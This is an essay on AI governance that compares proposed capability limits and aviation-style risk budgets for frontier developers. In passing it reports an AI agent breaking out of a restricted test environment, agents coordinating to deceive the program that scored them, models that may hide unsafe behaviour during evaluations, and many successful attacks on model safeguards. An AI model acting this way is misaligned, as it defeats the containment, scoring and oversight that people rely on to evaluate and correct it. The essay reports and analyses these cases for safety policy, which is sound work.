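In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a numerical limit that every developer could share, but on a measure of capability rather than risk. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity scores of the company's models and argued that developers should use this metric to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

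Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. If a model always gives the correct next word a one in four chance, its perplexity is four. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the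 first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for it, or say who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Supporters of shared rules argue that without them, cautious developers fall behind. In September an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. The company says this pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

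Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published his company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit:

- It does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.
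- Developers can change the figure by adjusting how they train or evaluate a model.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, includes these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
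| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. OpenAI's data also suggest that a model can be more capable without having a lower loss. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, despite almost three years of progress between them.

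A limit might still slow development. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capabilities grew about half as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

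Even if it worked well, a limit on perplexity would be a capability threshold and would not set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Two models with the same perplexity can pose very different risks if one has better safeguards or fewer people can use it. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would individually adopt common limits, so each would face the same limit whether three developers or thirty had reached it, although thirty would probably create more risk.

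According to oaoage, Anthropic prefers to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are more closely related to particular dangers than perplexity is, but a regulator would still need a risk model to turn any of them into a probability of harm.

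## Whether an AI risk budget could be divided as aviation divides its own

Suppose that a society settled on a yearly probability of AI catastrophe that it would tolerate. A regulator could give each developer a share of that probability, and each developer could divide its share among the hazards its systems create. With a limit of 10^-4 a year, ten developers and ten hazards each, the result is

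10^-4 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 10^-6 per hazard per year.

The numbers are only an illustration, since no regulator has set such a limit. The table shows how the total depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | Limit per developer | Limit per hazard | Total if everyone is at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten developers share 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 10^-4 |
| An eleventh joins and receives the same share | 10^-5 | 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
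| An eleventh joins and the regulator recalculates | 9.1 × 10^-6 | 9.1 × 10^-7 | 10^-4 |
| Ten developers may each use the whole 10^-4 | 10^-4 | 10^-5 | 10^-3 |

In the last row, the regulator might believe it had limited the risk to one in 10,000 a year while permitting one in 1,000.

People disagree about whether aviation is a good model for an AI risk budget. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a report from a European think tank, argues that advanced AI should have strict risk thresholds, as other high-risk technologies do. *Bounding the Black Box* treats aviation's 10^-9 as proof that quantitative thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adopts aviation's principle that graver risks require stronger evidence, but rejects a numerical target. He argues that AI has no accident statistics to start from,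 no well-defined failure modes, and no conditions stable enough for a rate to stay meaningful.

### Equal rates and a rationed total

Aviation is a weaker precedent for dividing risk among companies than it looks. The FAA applies the same 10^-9 limit to every aircraft type, so Boeing's limits do not change when Airbus certifies a new airliner. EUROCONTROL measured every European state against one rate, 1.55 × 10^-8 accidents per flight hour. Neither body was dividing a fixed number of accidents, so a newcomer did not lower the limit for anyone else.

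Equal rates work because different aircraft carry different people. A passenger on an Airbus is not exposed to system failures on a Boeing flying elsewhere, so passengers get the same protection however many manufacturers there are. A global AI catastrophe would harm people regardless of whose system caused it, so everyone is exposed to every developer's risk in the same year, and the risks add up. AI developers therefore resemble the radar, radios and flight-plan computer of a single control centre, which have to share one target because they all serve the same aircraft.

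Aviation divides a fixed total in such cases, but one organisation manages all the parts. A manufacturer that divides a budget of 10^-9 between a valve and a lock can give the valve a larger share if the lock turns out better than expected. AI developers are competitors, and none of them can reassign another's share. Even within a single aircraft, the Concorde authorities gave up checking whether the total stayed under a cap.

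There are better precedents outside aviation. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes an AI version of the European Union's carbon market, which caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits. Emissions covered by that market have fallen by roughly 47%. Under the proposal, a regulator would cap the computation available for high-stakes training runs, and a developer with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. If two developers each wanted to use 100 units of computation, and independent evaluations gave one a multiplier of 0.5 and the other a multiplier of 2, the first would need 50 permits and the second 200.

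Under this scheme a newcomer has to buy permits from the others or at auction, so the total doesn't rise. But that total measures weighted computation, and Christoph himself warns that "Compute is not harm". The permits would limit risk only if the multipliers matched the risk per unit of computation, which somebody would still have to estimate. Ten small training runs could also use as many permits as one large run and be much less dangerous.

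*Risk contracts*, a LessWrong forum post that its author calls a crackpot idea, proposes trading risk. Each person alive in 2016 might receive a risk budget of 10^-15, or about 7.5 × 10^-6 in total. Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world would first have to buy enough budget to cover the risk. Commenters objected that nobody can measure such small probabilities, and the author replied that upper bounds are enough. Upper bounds are enough for the arithmetic, but somebody still has to establish them.

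### Agreeing on a total

A regulator has to define a catastrophe before limiting its probability. At a probability of 10^-4 a year, an event that kills a million people means 100 expected deaths a year, while one that kills all eight billion means 800,000. A single overall limit would treat these events alike, so the regulator would probably need several, with lower limits for worse outcomes. Some harms may also have no common scale. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, list economic losses, physical harm, loss of trust and violations of rights, and find no settled way to combine them into one judgement about a system.

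A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the budget to mass deaths and borrowing a value from another industry. Britain considers a nuclear plant's risk to the public unacceptable if it gives a person more than a 10^-4 chance of death a year. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, limiting its probability to 10^-4 a year would hold each person's risk to that same level. This is a loose limit by the British standard, because the regulator considers the risk broadly acceptable only below 10^-6 a year.

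Koessler and colleagues want regulators to make the choice but note that the public can take part through consultations, as it has for nuclear safety. *Risk contracts* adds that any explicit calculation would be better than a taboo on discussing a risk above zero. Agreeing on a total would be politically difficult, but nothing about AI makes it technically impossible.

### A baseline without accidents

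The Concorde derivation began with an observed accident rate, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues single out loss of control over AI systems as a risk that lacks relevant historical data.

However, the accident record served two purposes in aviation, and a regulator could find substitutes for both. The record helped set the total, which can instead come from comparisons with other industries. It also showed what share to assign to aircraft systems, but shares can be equal, as ICAO's thirds are, or come from expert judgement. *Dark Speculation* gives a precedent from insurance, where US law requires insurers to evaluate kinds of terrorist attack that have never happened and to assign losses to them.

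Present expert estimates are far above the illustrative limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted cost-effective safety measures, the experts still put the probability of catastrophe above 5% for every risk, and above 10% for five of them. Over the study's five-year period, 5% is about 1% a year, so each risk alone would be about a hundred times the limit for all AI risks together.

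The study acknowledges that some biases may inflate these estimates, and it finds that they agree with those from forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. But even if the true probabilities were a tenth as large, each risk would still be ten times the whole budget.

A regulator that believed even the lower risk figures would have no risk budget to divide. It could forbid most development until the risk fell, or start with a much looser total limit and tighten it on a schedule. Aviation regulators did not face this choice because they set their limits close to the safety level the industry had already achieved.

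A regulator could also do without an accident record by limiting only how much each new model increases risk, but small increases compound. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10%, it ends up 2.6 times as high (1.1^10). Ziosi and colleagues cite warnings about this "boiling frog" problem. A regulator could prevent it by measuring every increase against the risk on a fixed date, provided it could estimate that risk.

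### What to count the risk against

Flight hours are a good unit of exposure because one hour in an airliner is much like another, but an hour of AI use could mean helping with homework or running commands on a company's servers. Some of the danger arises before the public has used a model, when the developer uses it internally. Navaie adds that the possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited, so no programme of tests can "close the denominator of the failure probability".

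The best alternative to the flight hour is the calendar year, which nuclear regulators already use. A yearly limit on total risk stays fixed as people use AI more, while a limit per hour of use would let the total grow.

Measuring risk per year does not help the regulator compare developers, though. In the illustration, a company with a billion users and a laboratory with a thousand customers each get 10^-5. The regulator could weight the shares by users, revenue or computation, but every choice would favour some developers. If shares followed the number of users, for example, the company that had grown fastest could take the largest risks.

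A yearly budget also renews each year, so a limit of 10^-4 a year permits a risk of about 1% over a century. In the discussion of *Risk contracts*, the author wanted a budget that runs out. One commenter defended renewal with the example of Russian roulette: a player who survives a round still has their whole future, so they have lost nothing from the risk already taken. The commenter is right about the player's position after the round, but a regulator sets its limit beforehand. When it chooses 10^-4 a year it also chooses 1% a century, and for an irreversible harm it should decide whether it accepts both.

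### Counting the developers and the hazards

Developers seem easy to count. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that because few firms build the most advanced systems, the law can identify and track them without greatly expanding the government's capacity. This is the best argument that a complete list of developers is possible, and it is sound as long as the danger comes only from those firms.

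But other companies adapt these models and build them into products, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that this blurs the line between developers and users. If a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) can be downloaded, thousands of people may modify it. The regulator then has to decide whether each of them needs a share of the risk budget or whether the original developer is responsible for them all.

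Hazards are harder to count. According to *Dark Speculation*, nobody can fully enumerate even the relevant events for the most advanced AI. The count could start from the expert survey's list of 24 risks, which would reduce the limit per hazard from 10^-6 to about 4.2 × 10^-7. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which draws lessons from aerospace for auditing AI, warns that the sum of the tiny probabilities is what matters in a complex system. If that sum keeps growing, a catastrophe becomes practically certain.

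The Concorde authorities were unsure how many failure conditions to count, so they assumed a hundred. But engineers could work through an aircraft's functions one by one, and accidents would eventually reveal a serious omission. An AI regulator that assumed a hundred would be much less likely to discover its mistake in time.

A total can be divided without knowing the number of claimants. If the first receives half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, the shares never add up to more than the total. *Risk contracts* uses a series of this kind for AI systems that build their own successors, with each successor receiving a fixed fraction of its parent's budget. If that fraction is half, and one unit of safety work halves the risk, each generation needs one unit more than the last. Starting from one unit, ten generations need 55 units altogether.

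Dividing the total this way among companies would be harsh on latecomers. The first developer would receive 5 × 10^-5 a year and the tenth 10^-4 ÷ 1,024, or about 10^-7. The first would be allowed about 500 times as much risk merely for arriving early, so a regulator would do better to reserve part of the total for newcomers.

### Harm that belongs to no single developer

Developers may fail together, for instance because they all rely on the same flawed safety method. The budget remains valid in that case, because the probability that at least one developer fails is still no greater than the sum of their individual probabilities. But relations between developers can also raise the individual probabilities or create risks that the sum doesn't include.

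Suppose one developer releases a tool that makes it easier to steal AI models, and this raises another developer's risk from 10^-5 to 3 × 10^-5 a year. If the second developer assessed its risk before the release, the ten shares still appear to add up to 10^-4, but the true sum is 1.2 × 10^-4. If it updates its assessment, the sum is correct, but the developer now exceeds its share because of a competitor's decision.

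Other harms arise only when systems interact, so assessing each system separately would miss them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research found AI agents in separate test environments coordinating to deceive the program that scored them. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of developers. Doubling the developers from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

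One remedy is for every developer to count any catastrophe in which its systems are involved. This would count joint harms more than once, which is wasteful but safe. However, each developer would need detailed knowledge of its competitors' systems. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that developers' lack of transparency already makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish who is liable for a harm.

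A second remedy is to divide the joint risk by formula. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an unsigned proposal for AI risk budgets, lists several methods, including the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose that developer A alone would create 3 units of risk, B alone would also create 3, and the two together would create 10. The interaction accounts for the remaining 4, which the Shapley value splits equally, so each developer is assigned 5. With ten developers, the regulator would have to estimate the risk for each of 1,023 combinations.

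The proposal's preferred method, Euler allocation, comes from finance:

**a developer's contribution = its activity × the rate at which total risk rises with that activity**

This method needs fewer estimates, but the contributions add up to the total only if doubling everyone's activity exactly doubles the risk. It works for investment portfolios because doubling every investment doubles the possible loss. If the risk comes from encounters between pairs of systems, doubling the activity roughly quadruples it, as with mid-air collisions between aircraft, and the contributions add up to twice the real total.

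Aviation has a milder version of this problem, since many height errors happen when one control centre hands an aircraft over to the next. Regional bodies include these errors in a total for the whole airspace and get both centres to fix the cause, without first dividing the risk between them. An AI regulator could similarly reserve part of the budget for interactions and investigate them itself.

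### Checking the shares

A regulator would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly probability of one is below 10^-4. A few years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence of safety, because even if the true risk were 10% a year, there would be a 35% chance of getting through a decade without one. Airline regulators can correct a limit after an accident, but an AI regulator may not be able to if the catastrophe is large enough.

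*The Alignment Trap* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that nobody can verify that a sufficiently complex AI system meets the levels of safety society will demand. It describes a "death valley" between error rates of about 1 in 100, which people can verify, and the rates below one in a million that they need. Its mathematical argument does not support this claim as written. The argument rules out verification only for error rates below roughly 2^-m, where m is the system's complexity. That threshold falls as complexity rises, from about 10^-9 when m is 30 to about 10^-30 when m is 100. A target of 10^-9 is well above the second threshold, so the argument does not rule out verifying that the more complex system meets it.

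The paper's practical argument is better. Commercial aviation became as safe as it is now over a century of learning from fatal crashes, under tight restrictions and with well-understood physics. AI developers work in a much more open environment and could not learn from a failure that nobody survived.

The case for numerical thresholds in *Bounding the Black Box* is weaker for software, because aviation authorities require software to be developed rigorously rather than to meet a failure rate. An AI model is closer to software than to a hydraulic valve, so aviation provides a precedent for requiring rigorous development of AI but little precedent for requiring a failure rate. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), AI researchers have so far done little to adapt software safety methods.

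The most promising argument that an AI risk budget could be verified comes from collision risk, which monitoring agencies estimate from altimeter errors and minutes flown at the wrong height. An AI regulator could similarly count how often safeguards fail or models attempt forbidden actions. It would still need a model to estimate risk from those counts, and the measurements would be less trustworthy than aviation's. Navaie warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation, whereas checking an altimeter does not change its accuracy.

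Assessors also need to be independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Navaie reviewed ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. The sample was small and he assessed it alone, but his 95% confidence interval puts at most 28% of such papers as citing one of these checks.

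A budget would give developers more reason to report low risk estimates, because a developer with a lower estimate could do more within its share or, if shares were tradable, sell the unused part. *Quantified Risk Budgeting* favours budgets but calls verification the weakest link in applying them to AI. It suggests making developers financially responsible for safety failures and giving independent testers the power to block a release. Those measures would help, but liability is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would be many times what the company could pay.

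### Who would hold the total

An authority that rations risk must be able to refuse a developer because others have used up the budget. If ten developers had already taken up the whole 10^-4, the authority would have to turn away an eleventh, however good its safeguards, unless the others gave up part of their shares. Aviation regulators do not use this power; the FAA never refuses an airliner because other manufacturers have used up a worldwide limit on crashes.

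The authority would also have to be international. If five countries each set a national budget of 10^-4 for a global catastrophe, people in all five would face a total risk of up to 5 × 10^-4. Countries have agreed on a common safety target through ICAO, but that target is a rate, so no country has to give up flights when another's traffic grows. Under a fixed AI total, one country's companies could expand only if another's reduced their risk. Governments that regard AI as a source of economic and military power would find that hard to accept.

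One argument for such an authority is that the companies that matter most are few and operate from a small number of countries, so a limited coalition could cover much of the risk. Christoph suggests that countries in a coalition recognise one another's audits, so that responsible developers would not have to repeat them.

A more modest authority, without the power to refuse anyone, could collect every developer's risk estimates, add them up, include its own estimate of the risk from interactions, and publish the total with its uncertainty. Aviation's regional monitoring agencies do much the same, and a region that exceeds its target usually gets an investigation and repairs rather than a ban. The published total could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but it would at least help governments see when individually acceptable risks added up to an unacceptable total.

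### Practices that do not need precise probabilities

Much of aviation's method would be useful even if nobody could calculate the shares. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's requirements cannot transfer to AI systems but can to the documents that govern them. For instance, aviation ties an approval to the context in which the evidence was valid. A safety document for an AI model could state which version and uses it covers, and which changes would outdate it.

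The limit for each developer depends on how many others will have the same limit. A regulator could publish the number it assumed and commit to a review if the real number exceeds it. The same approach would work for capability thresholds, which otherwise stay the same however many companies reach them. EUROCONTROL asked states for similar reviews of their targets, but the FAA still uses a limit based on the Concorde authorities' guess of a hundred failure conditions.

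*Safety Cases* (2024), a proposal for how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, recommends lower probability thresholds for more extreme risks. If the probabilities are too uncertain to use, the regulator can instead require stricter evidence for worse outcomes. Aviation's software standard does this with five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. This works only if developers classify the severity of failures correctly, which Boeing failed to do with the 737 MAX. If an AI developer considers a failure minor because its staff would notice and shut the system down, it should have to test whether they do.

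**No reliance on a single safeguard.** Aviation bans catastrophic single failures. Similarly, an AI developer could have to show that no catastrophe would follow if someone got past any one of its protections, such as a model's training to refuse dangerous requests or a filter on its answers. People often get past such protections. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The developer would also have to show that its protections are independent. If the filter is a copy of the model it supervises, the same attack may get past both, which would count as a single failure by the FAA's definition.

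When a manufacturer cannot validate an important assumption, the FAA wants extra caution in the analysis or the design. Experience in service can later justify relaxing it, for example with longer intervals between checks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are also expected to include a safety margin, which must allow for tests that underestimate a model, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people circumvent. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. A company that considers a benchmark score of 70 dangerous could include a margin by adding safeguards at 60. In the illustrative budget, the regulator could hold back half the total. Each of the ten developers would then receive 5 × 10^-6 a year, and 5 × 10^-5 would remain for newcomers, interactions and overlooked hazards. Nobody can show that half is enough, but holding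 back nothing would mean assuming that none of these will occur.

**Incident reporting.** Public collections of AI incidents, including the AI Incident Database and one run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, depend on voluntary reports and lack a common format. A regulator could make reporting compulsory and also collect data on how much people use each system, which it needs to turn incident counts into rates. It should not rank developers by the number of incidents they report, because aviation's experience with height errors suggests that the most honest would often look the worst. *Safety Cases* recommends withdrawing a system's approval immediately if new evidence undermines the original argument for its safety. It also recommends that independent experts prepare a "risk case" against each system, which could reveal hazards the developer missed. Incident reports should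 name every AI system involved, including those of other companies, so that investigators can find interactions that separate assessments leave out.
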